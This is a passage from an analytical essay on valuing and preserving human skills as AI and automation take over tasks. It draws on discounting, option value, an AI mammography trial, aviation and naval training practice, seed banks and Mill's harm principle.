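Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, and most philosophers who write about the subject agree. At a δ of 3%, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as the same well-being today, and it is hard to see why a person's date of birth should matter so much. Ramsey had earlier taken a different view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, he told a Cambridge discussion society in 1925 that the end of the world was so far off that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

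Even someone who counts everyone equally can discount the future for the risk that there will be no later people. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted this, and *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) develops a theory around it. But this justifies a δ no higher than the risk of extinction. Even Stern's δ of 0.1% a year corresponds to a chance of almost one in ten that humanity dies out within a century.

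Many economists object that a δ near zero asks too much of people alive now. In a simple economy where investment always returns 5% a year, the best share of output to save is

(5% − δ) / (σ × 5%)

Nordhaus's values give a saving rate of 40%, Cline's give 67%, and Stern's give 98%, which would leave people almost nothing to live on. The economist Tjalling Koopmans concluded that nobody should settle on a value of δ before checking what it would require. This is good advice, but it doesn't show that later people matter less. Keeping δ at zero and raising σ to 2 would lower the saving rate to 50%, because a higher σ gives more weight to earlier, poorer generations.

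Koopmans and Peter Diamond also showed that no numerical measure can at once treat infinitely many generations equally, always prefer an improvement for one generation that harms no other, and change only slightly when people's well-being changes slightly. But even a tiny δ avoids this problem, so the result gives no reason to choose 3%.

Another approach is to discount later losses at market interest rates. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, examines four reasons for doing this and agrees with philosophers' criticisms of all but one. One argument for market rates is that a society can help later people by investing for them. If it could earn 5% a year elsewhere, preserving a skill that yields only 3% might be a poor way to help. This argument is convincing where money can replace what people have lost. People who can't spin could use a large fund to buy cloth,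 but they might not be able to buy the public's ability to judge its government.

A positive δ can also justify using up something that people can't replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple model where production needs an exhaustible resource, such as oil. With any positive δ, the best plan lets consumption eventually fall towards zero, whereas consumption can grow indefinitely if δ is zero. People can usually relearn a skill, so this result matters mainly for capacities that a society couldn't rebuild.

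Even if later well-being isn't discounted, what the craft should do still depends on the growth rate. With growth of 4% instead of 2%, Cline's values would give a discount rate of 6%, and the tool would be worth about +40.

### Counting the loss when it happens

Discounting later losses requires forecasting them far into the future. An alternative is to record the loss of a capacity in the year it happens, as firms do when their machines wear out. A firm that earns £25,000 more by wearing out £30,000 worth of machinery is £5,000 worse off.

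*Inclusive wealth* extends this idea to everything that a society can draw on later, including education, health, knowledge and ecosystems as well as roads and factories. To judge a year, we add the change in each stock to the benefits people enjoyed:

result for the year = benefit + sum of (change in each stock × its shadow price)

A *shadow price* is the estimated worth to society of one more unit of something that has no market price. In the craft example, with the tool, one more unit of skill adds 1.25 to next year's output, and this gain shrinks by 5% each year after that. The shadow price of skill is the present value of these gains, 1.25/(*r* + 0.05), which is 12.5 when the discount rate *r* is 5%.

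In the first year the tool adds 25 to output, but the stock of skill falls by 2. At 12.5 per unit, that loss is also worth 25, so the net result is zero, the same as the sum over an unlimited future. In year 10, output is still 4.9 above its old level, but skill falls by another 1.2, a loss worth 15, so the net result is a loss of about 10.

However, the result still depends on the discount rate, which is disputed. At 3%, the shadow price is 15.6 and there is a loss of about 6 in the first year. At 7%, the shadow price is 10.4 and there is a gain of about 4 in the first year.

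### Why the price is hard to find

The market puts a price on some skills, but a wage reflects what a skill is worth to an employer and leaves out what other people learn from the person who has it. If a tool does the same work more cheaply, wages may fall just as the remaining experts become more important for training others and correcting the tool.

The skill's value also depends on how people will use it. If the craft's tool worked equally well whatever its users knew, the skill would be valuable only for its other uses, such as filling in when the tool breaks down, and someone would have to estimate how often that will happen.

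The harm from losing a skilled person can depend on how many others remain. Losing one person who can train pilots makes little difference to a country that has 5,000 of them, but it may leave a country that has five unable to train enough successors. A value placed on the skill while it is plentiful will therefore be too low once it is scarce, especially near a tipping point.

Some capacities have no unit of measurement. A test score can serve as a measure of skill at reading scans, but nobody knows of a comparable measure for a public's political judgement. A capacity's final value, meaning its worth for its own sake, is even harder to quantify, because no amount of lost output corresponds to it.

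Leaving these stocks out effectively values them at zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies that count only physical capital, such as factories, roads and buildings, typically value a country's capital at about three years' output. With human skills, knowledge and nature included, the true figure might be more than 20 years' output. Even a rough value could therefore be better than none. If people can't agree on one, they can work out how high it would have to be to cancel the benefit. For the craft's first year, that value is 12.5 per unit of skill, and people can then debate whether the skill is worth more.

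### The value of keeping a choice open

People often don't know whether they will need a capacity, and they may gain by keeping it until they know more. *Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea into environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not what might be found in the forest, and it can't restore the forest after clearing it.

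A capacity can be like that forest. Suppose a government pays for the only college that trains people to run the electricity grid by hand when its automatic controls fail. Closing the college would save 10 in this period and 10 in the next. By the next period the government will know how reliable the controls are. There is a 30% chance that it will need the skill, making it worth 50, and a 70% chance that the skill will be worth nothing. If the college closes now, its teachers will leave and nobody will be able to reopen it.

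| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Close now | 10 + 10 | 20 |
| Keep the college in both periods | 0.3 × 50 | 15 |
| Keep it now, decide in the next period | (0.3 × 50) + (0.7 × 10) | 22 |

A government does better by waiting to decide whether to close the college, because it can then keep the college if the skill proves useful and close it otherwise. If it compared only closing the college now with keeping it for good, it would close it. The option value is 2, the amount by which waiting beats the best decision it could commit to now.

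This result depends on how hard the closure is to reverse. If reopening the college cost nothing, the government should close it now and reopen it only if necessary, a plan worth 10 + 15 + 7 = 32. If reopening cost *c*, that plan would be worth 32 − 0.3*c*, so waiting would be better only if *c* were more than about 33. The case for keeping any capacity is similarly stronger when it would be harder to rebuild.

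The result also depends on the government learning something while it waits. If it would know no more in the next period than it does today, waiting would be worth at most 15, and it should close the college at once. This would be the case if it delayed "to see what happens" but collected no evidence.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argue that it does in more cases than economists had recognised, but may not when people strongly prefer steady consumption from year to year. Option value may also be small. In a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica reported by the OECD, it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

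Another reason to keep a choice open is that future generations may want different things. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that uncertainty about future preferences can be a strong reason to conserve something, and that under certain conditions this uncertainty has the same effect as a lower discount rate. This matters for slow losses because people who grow up without an ability may not miss it, but their children might want it back.

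### How often would AI have to fail?

A break-even calculation can help when nobody knows the size of a loss. In one medical example, the evidence of benefit comes from a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI helped the radiologists spot cancers and sorted the scans by whether they needed one reader or two.

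In the trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Doctors diagnosed the rest before the next round of screening or within two years. False alarms were equally rare in both groups. This is a substantial benefit, and the trial is far stronger evidence than most studies of deskilling.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the radiologists' unaided detection later fell by the same proportion as that of the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study, who went from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would then be

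73.8% × (22.4 / 28.4) = 58.2%

If AI were unavailable for a share *u* of the time, the clinics would on average detect 80.5% × (1 − *u*) + 58.2% × *u*. That equals the old 73.8% when

*u* = (80.5 − 73.8) / (80.5 − 58.2) = 0.30

AI would therefore have to be unavailable about 30% of the time, or 110 days a year, to cancel the gain. If it failed for one week a year, the clinics would still detect about 80.1% of cancers.

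The Polish result is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to one of 10.5, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, and the break-even point changes a great deal across that range.

| Fall in the Polish study | Radiologists' unaided detection | Time AI must be unavailable to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points | 69.6% | 62% |
| 6.0 points | 58.2% | 30% |
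| 10.5 points | 46.5% | 20% |

Even with the largest fall in unaided skill, patients would be better off with AI unless it failed on one day in five. If unaided skill didn't fall, as in the Norwegian and Japanese studies, no amount of downtime would make detection worse than before. The calculation also exaggerates the harm from a short failure, because a clinic can usually postpone screening for a week.

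But it leaves out several losses that could matter more than occasional downtime:

- **Training.** New radiologists who had always worked with AI might never reach 58.2% unaided, and they would have fewer colleagues who could teach them to read scans alone.
- **New diseases.** AI trained on past scans might miss a new kind of abnormality, and radiologists who had stopped searching for themselves might miss it too.
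- **Research.** Someone has to notice signs that nobody has described yet, and to check whether the next AI system is better than the last.

The calculation also covers only two cases, AI working and AI switched off. A system that became less accurate without anyone noticing could do harm even if it was available all year. The 73.8% may also be too low. If the same radiologists read scans for both groups, any skill they had already lost would have reduced that figure and made AI look slightly better than it was.

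The calculation also leaves out some benefits, such as the time AI saved radiologists in reading scans, which they could spend on other patients. The calculation shows that temporary failures alone are a weak argument against AI in this kind of screening. A stronger argument would need evidence about training, new diseases or research.

### Values that share no scale

In the mammography calculation, the benefits and losses are both measured in cancers that doctors find or miss. Many decisions have no such common unit. For example, a society might have to choose between better medical care and a public that understands how its institutions work.

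Philosophers call two options *incommensurable* if neither is better but they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. Adding a seventh day at the beach doesn't make the holiday better than the course, as it would if the two were equally good. Similarly, someone might be unable to rank excellent care run by machines few people understand against slightly worse care and more capable citizens. They may still be unable to choose after the machine-run care improves by another 1%.

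Some philosophers doubt that any options are truly incommensurable, and think people just find them hard to compare. The practical difficulty is much the same either way, and a single total would hide a decision about values. It may be more honest to list cancers detected, costs, unaided skill and public understanding separately, so that people can see what they would be giving up.

When values are incommensurable, a series of choices can be unreasonable even if each choice is reasonable on its own. The philosopher John Broome discusses the biblical story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable. Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain and, once there, reasonably turn back. But he would then have damaged his son's trust for nothing, and would be worse off than if he had stayed at home.

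A society could make the same mistake with a tool. Suppose it adopts the tool, lets its experts retire, and then bans the tool because it has come to value their skill more. It now has neither the tool nor the experts. It may never be able to prove which of the two was better to keep, but it could have seen that this course was worse than never adopting the tool. So when values can't be measured on a common scale, a society has good reason to choose one course and keep to it unless new evidence appears.

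### What does waiting cost?

Forgoing present benefits to avoid later losses can also harm people. In the Swedish trial, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers between screenings for every 1,000 women in the AI group, and 1.76 for every 1,000 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance. But if it is real, a programme that screens a million women and delays AI for one round to protect its radiologists' skill would have about 210 more such cancers. Some of those women might die of cancers that AI would have helped doctors catch in time.

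Such a loss is as irreversible as the loss of a skill. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change. Governments might wait to avoid spending money they can't recover, but warming continues while they wait, and some of the damage may be permanent. Considering irreversible losses on only one side can therefore lead to the wrong decision. In the college example, waiting cost the government 10 in the first period. If it had cost more than 12, closing the college at once would have been better.

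Discounting adds to the loss from delay, because later benefits count for less. At a discount rate of 7%, the craft's tool is worth about 64 in total, and adopting it a year late would lose about 4. At 3%, the tool does more harm than good, and the same delay would save about 6. People who disagree about the discount rate may therefore also disagree about whether delay causes a loss.

Delay may not produce the information people are waiting for. Radiologists who never use AI can't show what years of using it would do to their skill. If every clinic waited, patients would lose the benefit and researchers would learn little about the danger. Giving AI to some clinics first would reduce both problems.

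## Can a society keep the benefit without losing the capacity?

A society can usually adopt a helpful tool and still keep up some unaided practice. In the craft example, output falls to 75 in the long run if people use the tool for everything. If they instead use it for four-fifths of their work and do the rest unaided, each unit of skill produces 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, slightly less than the 1.25 it produces when they use the tool for everything.

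Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much people learn from the unaided work. If they learn no more from it than from any other work, yearly practice rises from 3 to 3.4, skill settles at 68 and output at about 82. If they choose the cases that teach the most, and practice rises to 4.5, skill settles at 90 and output at 108, leaving them permanently better off than before the tool arrived. To bring output back to its earlier level of 100, they need to recover a little under three-fifths of the lost practice.

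Other remedies protect different things:

| Remedy | What it can preserve | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required practice | Skills people need at short notice | Time, and sometimes worse results | Recent practice goes with better skill, but the rules themselves are poorly tested |
| A reserve of unaided checkers | The ability to catch errors when a tool fails | Training and testing | A model with invented figures |
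| Stored variety | Options that nobody uses now | Storage and renewal | Real recoveries in farming |
| Better pooling | Shared knowledge | Upkeep of forums, archives and professional bodies | A model |
| Limits on AI accuracy | Reasons to learn | Worse advice now | The same model |
| Training AI on long-term effects | Users' own abilities | Slow, expensive measurement | Mostly a proposal |

### Practice as part of the job

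The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has encouraged hand flying for more than a decade. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) responded to flight data showing an increase in manual handling errors. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) suggests having pilots sometimes fly a whole departure or arrival by hand, and perhaps a whole flight. It leaves the decision to the captain, who must consider the weather, the traffic and the crew's condition. It advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". By then the FAA had also added manoeuvres to airlines' training requirements, including manual flight without reliable speed readings, the problem the crew of Air France flight 447 faced.

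European airlines' policies on hand flying vary widely. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), some require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends that pilots practise hand flying but doesn't require it. EASA is also more cautious about extensive hand flying on ordinary flights than the FAA is in *Flightpath Management* (2022), and wants airlines to monitor how it affects precision.

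We can't easily tell how well this advice works without good records of how often pilots fly by hand, and the FAA lacked them when auditors checked in 2016. A working group that advised the FAA wrote that skills such as recognising failures "erode quickly if not practiced", but the simulator study it cited, by Casner and colleagues, didn't follow pilots over time. Researchers might get better evidence from Europe by comparing pilots who fly similar routes for airlines with different rules.

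Nuclear regulators are stricter. Gan and Gan describe the American rules, under which a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Hours are easy to check, but an operator can work many quiet shifts without practising anything difficult, so the rules also require a yearly operating test and yearly practice of specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary.

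### How the US Navy went back to the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching navigation by the stars throughout the fleet in 2006, restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011, and brought it back to the Naval Academy in 2015. Accounts differ on when the academy had stopped teaching it. Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) reports that the academy cut its required course in 1998, while *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) dates the removal to 2006. Both can be right, because some lessons continued after the course ended.

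The risk of jamming was one reason for the return. Another, according to KCUR (2016), a public radio station, was that the Navy wanted its officers to understand the fundamentals. Arneson, who wrote for the academy, points out that cyberattacks aren't the likeliest cause of failure, since satellites can malfunction and ships can lose power.

The main sacrifice was training time. The Navy had dropped the subject to make room for a complex electronic system, and its head of training told Michigan Public (2016) that "we don't have infinite training time available". The skill is also a poor substitute for satellites when they are working. A good navigator with a sextant, which measures the height of a star above the horizon, can fix a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles. That is accurate enough in the middle of an ocean, but a satellite receiver is accurate to within feet.

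The academy's new lessons preserved very little of the skill. They lasted three hours and, as Ocean Navigator found, covered theory but not how to use a sextant. The Navy's Surface Warfare School gave officers 26 hours, including sextant practice. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the Navy lengthened its course for navigators from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and now orders ships to practise on open-ocean crossings.

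An instructor on that course says that students who start with the older methods can look at the electronic display and notice when it "doesn't look right". If so, practising the old skill also helps people oversee the tool that replaced it. He adds that graduates are more confident, but that doesn't show they are more accurate. The Navy could easily test accuracy, because a crew can compare each practice fix with the satellite position. The practice is also safe, since the satellite system keeps working while the crew practise without it.

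The Navy could rebuild the training partly because other people had kept the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and shared its materials with the Naval Academy. A private foundation that kept expert navigators in touch had closed in 2002 because, its founder said, "the old celestial navigators all passed away". If every college had dropped the training, as the Navy did in 2006, relearning the skill would have been harder.

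### How large a reserve is enough?

An organisation doesn't need all its staff to stay in practice if it keeps a reserve of people who can check work unaided. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with an excellent automated checker lets its staff's skill fade until they catch only 21.5% of errors when the checker fails. Suppose a rule requires that staff can always catch at least half. The table shows the total cost per period, including training, practice and the expected harm from uncaught errors.

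| Automated checker | Cost without the rule | Cost with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Good | 1.203 | 1.203 |
| Excellent | 0.701 | 0.807 |

The rule adds nothing to the total with the weaker checkers, because those organisations keep enough skill anyway. With the excellent checker it adds about 15%, but the total is still less than half the total with the mediocre one. The organisation can therefore keep most of the benefit and a useful reserve of skill. These figures come from an invented case, and a real organisation would have to measure its own.

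The reserve also has to last until help arrives. Suppose the staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. They must cope alone for the first period and the next three, so they need to start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.37

An organisation that starts at exactly 1 and promises to retrain people in an emergency will fall below the standard before the training takes effect.

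Catching 90% of errors instead of 50% takes about 3.4 times as much skill. Tolerating 20% false alarms instead of 5% during the breakdown roughly halves the skill needed to catch 90% of errors. An organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can pause the work, use a second automated checker or call in outside experts quickly.

Organisations probably won't voluntarily keep a large enough reserve of skill if other people suffer from their mistakes. In the model, an organisation that has the good checker and bears all the harm from its mistakes keeps enough skill to catch 50% of errors when the checker fails. If it bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps enough to catch 23%. Making it liable for the rest would give it more reason to train people, and a minimum standard would set the level of skill directly.

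### Variety in a freezer

Seed banks store varieties that farmers aren't growing but may need again, as they needed ordinary maize after the blight of 1970. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in Norway in 2008, holds spare copies of more than a million seed samples from other collections. After the Syrian civil war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew some of their copies in 2015, planted them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh seed to the vault.

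Storing seeds costs little compared with persuading farmers to grow crops that yield less, but frozen seeds slowly die, so someone has to test them and grow replacements. They also don't adapt to new pests or weather, whereas a crop can when farmers replant the best of each harvest. And a seed bank helps people recover from an epidemic, but only varied fields can limit the damage in the first year.

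Skills are harder to store than seeds. A manual or a film can preserve part of a method, and the Finnish accountants relearned their work from old forms and records. But the Hawaiians who wanted to sail to Tahiti without instruments needed a living navigator. When a skill depends on practice, the closest thing to a seed bank is a small group of people who still use it.

### Pool the knowledge or blur the advice?

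To preserve shared knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues consider both pooling it better and limiting the accuracy of AI advice. In their model, better pooling always helps. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of ways to pool knowledge.

To limit accuracy, a regulator would add random error to the advice. Accuracy in the model is 1 divided by the variance of the advice, so adding an error with a variance of 3/8 to advice with a variance of 1/8 cuts its accuracy from 8 to 2. If effort is elastic enough to create a tipping point, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy with two stages:

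1. Suspend AI advice until the stock of general knowledge has grown safely past the tipping point. A community that already has enough knowledge can skip this stage.
2. Allow the advice again, but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run.

In the invented community with an elasticity of 1, which has no tipping point and so needs only the cap, limiting accuracy to 2 instead of 8 raises the long-run share of successful decisions from 43% to 80%. But it lowers the first generation's share from 95% to 88%. The proof is based on average results over an unlimited future, so these early losses don't count, and neither would losses from suspending AI advice, even for a century.

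The right cap would also be hard to find. As pooling becomes very powerful, the best cap approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy that makes collapse inevitable. That fraction is five-sixths when the effort elasticity is 5. A regulator who didn't know the elasticity could easily set the cap too high, and leaving a wide margin for error would mean giving up useful advice.

Kallel and El Louadi call the limits politically infeasible. A company that made its product worse would lose customers to its rivals, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to accept a cap. An international agreement would need a definition of accuracy, which has many dimensions, and a way to verify it across borders. They concede that limits could work within a single profession, since several already restrict how people may give advice. They also acknowledge that warnings like those on medicines would be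 a lighter alternative.

Deliberate errors also raise an ethical problem, because some patients would get a wrong diagnosis so that doctors kept learning. Guided tutors keep learners working with less harm, because they withhold the answer instead of giving a wrong one.

Kallel and El Louadi prefer pooling because one country or profession can start without waiting for the rest. They suggest giving people recognition for useful contributions, or free access to AI in return for data and corrections. Pooling seems the better policy, but it has limits. In the model, new knowledge depends on effort multiplied by pooling, so if effort falls by 90%, pooling has to become ten times as effective to compensate. Pooling everything in one global source can also leave people worse informed than using several local sources, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of shared opinions. And pilots need practice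 to handle an autopilot failure, which a shared archive of instructions can't provide.

### Training AI on what happens later

Developers train chatbots largely on people's immediate reactions to single replies. Denton and colleagues want training to reflect effects that build up over months and years, such as whether users keep their skills. They call this *long-horizon alignment*.

They warn that a similar effort has already gone wrong. Companies that recommend videos and posts first trained their systems to win clicks. When they saw that clicks were a poor guide to what people wanted, many turned to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by how long people kept using the service. The same measure would be dangerous for chatbots, because a person who can no longer work without one will keep using it.

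A better signal would be how well people perform later without help. A developer could randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and test everyone unaided six months later. By the earlier calculation, detecting a loss of two correct answers in every hundred would take about 4,800 people per version if each person answered one question. A company with millions of users could recruit that many. But after six months the test would give it only one comparison between versions, while user ratings give it a judgement on each reply within seconds.

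Denton and colleagues add that studies that follow people over time are hard to run on a large scale, that many other things in users' lives affect the outcome, and that results usually arrive too late to shape the system. Random assignment would deal with the other influences, but not with the delay. A developer might also train for skills that are easy to test, such as arithmetic, and neglect judgement.

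Developers could instead reward behaviour that trials have linked to learning, such as giving hints. This would be quicker, but the same behaviour doesn't suit everyone. The students in Fischer's experiment learned more when they could use the tutor freely, and an accountant with a deadline may want only the answer. Denton and colleagues want developers to identify where users' present and later interests conflict, rather than replace what users want now with a fixed idea of what is good for them. This aim is more modest, but it still requires the missing measurements.

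### Who bears the cost of practice?

Unaided practice on real cases can harm the people whose cases they are. On the Swedish mammography trial's figures, if radiologists read a tenth of mammograms without AI, the share of cancers detected would fall to

80.5% − 0.1 × (80.5% − 73.8%) = 79.8%

This is a loss of about 0.7 percentage points, so screening would miss about seven more of every 1,000 women with cancer. Those women would be harmed, mostly for the benefit of later patients.

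Practising without AI leads to more errors if people start after their skill has declined. If unaided detection had already fallen to 58.2%, as in the earlier illustration, reading a tenth of scans without AI would lower overall detection by 2.2 percentage points, and screening would miss about 22 more of those 1,000 women. A clinic that expects to need the skill therefore has a reason to maintain it from the start.

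Clinics could avoid most of this harm. A radiologist could record her own opinion before she sees the AI system's marks, and then use both. Patients would keep the benefit of AI, but the clinic would lose some of the time AI saves. The radiologist could also practise on old scans with known results. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that staff have already verified. They also cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. But simulations may not include the full range of real cases.

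Some practice needs real consequences. Mill valued jury service because jurors decide something that matters, and a mock trial wouldn't give them the same responsibility. Hospitals already accept the risk of letting trainees treat patients under supervision. When such practice is necessary, it is fairer to tell people about it and spread the risk evenly than to let it fall on patients who can't choose another clinic.

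### May anyone require the effort?

Many people would rather use the tool and skip the practice. Mill wanted citizens to exercise their judgement, but he argued in *On Liberty* that society may compel adults only to prevent harm to others. A person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". On this principle, a government may not ban satnavs to improve drivers' memories. It may offer map-reading classes, and a student may ask a chatbot for hints only, because neither forces anyone.

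The obvious reply is that the loss often falls on others. This is convincing for pilots, because passengers may die if a pilot can't fly by hand. Mill wouldn't punish someone merely for being drunk, but he would punish a soldier or policeman for being drunk on duty. Similarly, a pilot takes on a duty to stay competent when she accepts the job, and an airline can make practice a condition of employment.

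The reply is weaker in the case of the programmer who stops explaining software faults in public. Other people lose the benefit of her explanations, but they had no right to demand it. If every such loss counted as harm, Mill's principle would protect almost no one's freedom.

Mill allowed society to compel some contributions, such as giving evidence in court and taking a fair share in the common defence. Jury service fits among these, and so do taxes that pay for seed banks, public archives and a reserve of experts. Paying volunteers to maintain a skill interferes with people much less than making everyone practise it. Paying volunteers works for navigation, where a few experts may be enough, but not for political judgement, which citizens can't delegate entirely. Even compulsory jury service can't make the people who attend think about the case.

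Someone also has to decide which capacities deserve protection. Kallel and El Louadi warn that any list of knowledge worth protecting reflects a view of whose expertise matters, and may just preserve today's professions. Hand-spinners, for example, could have argued that the nation needed to keep their skills in reserve. Denton and colleagues raise a similar problem for AI developers, because ideas of a good life differ between cultures and what benefits one user may harm other people. An official who chose everyone's mental exercises for them would also be uncomfortably close to Mill's good despot.

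Mill's view of schooling suggests a way to limit this power. He wanted the state to make sure every child was educated, and to check this with examinations, as Smith had proposed for people entering a trade. But he didn't want the state to run most schools, because he thought this would make people too alike. On disputed subjects, the examinations would test whether pupils knew what others believed and why, not whether they agreed.

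A regulator could require radiologists to find, without AI, a certain share of the cancers in a set of old scans, and let each hospital choose how to prepare them. This would keep training methods varied, though officials would still choose the test. To stop officials from protecting a skill out of habit, the requirement could expire after five years unless new evidence showed that patients still needed the skill.
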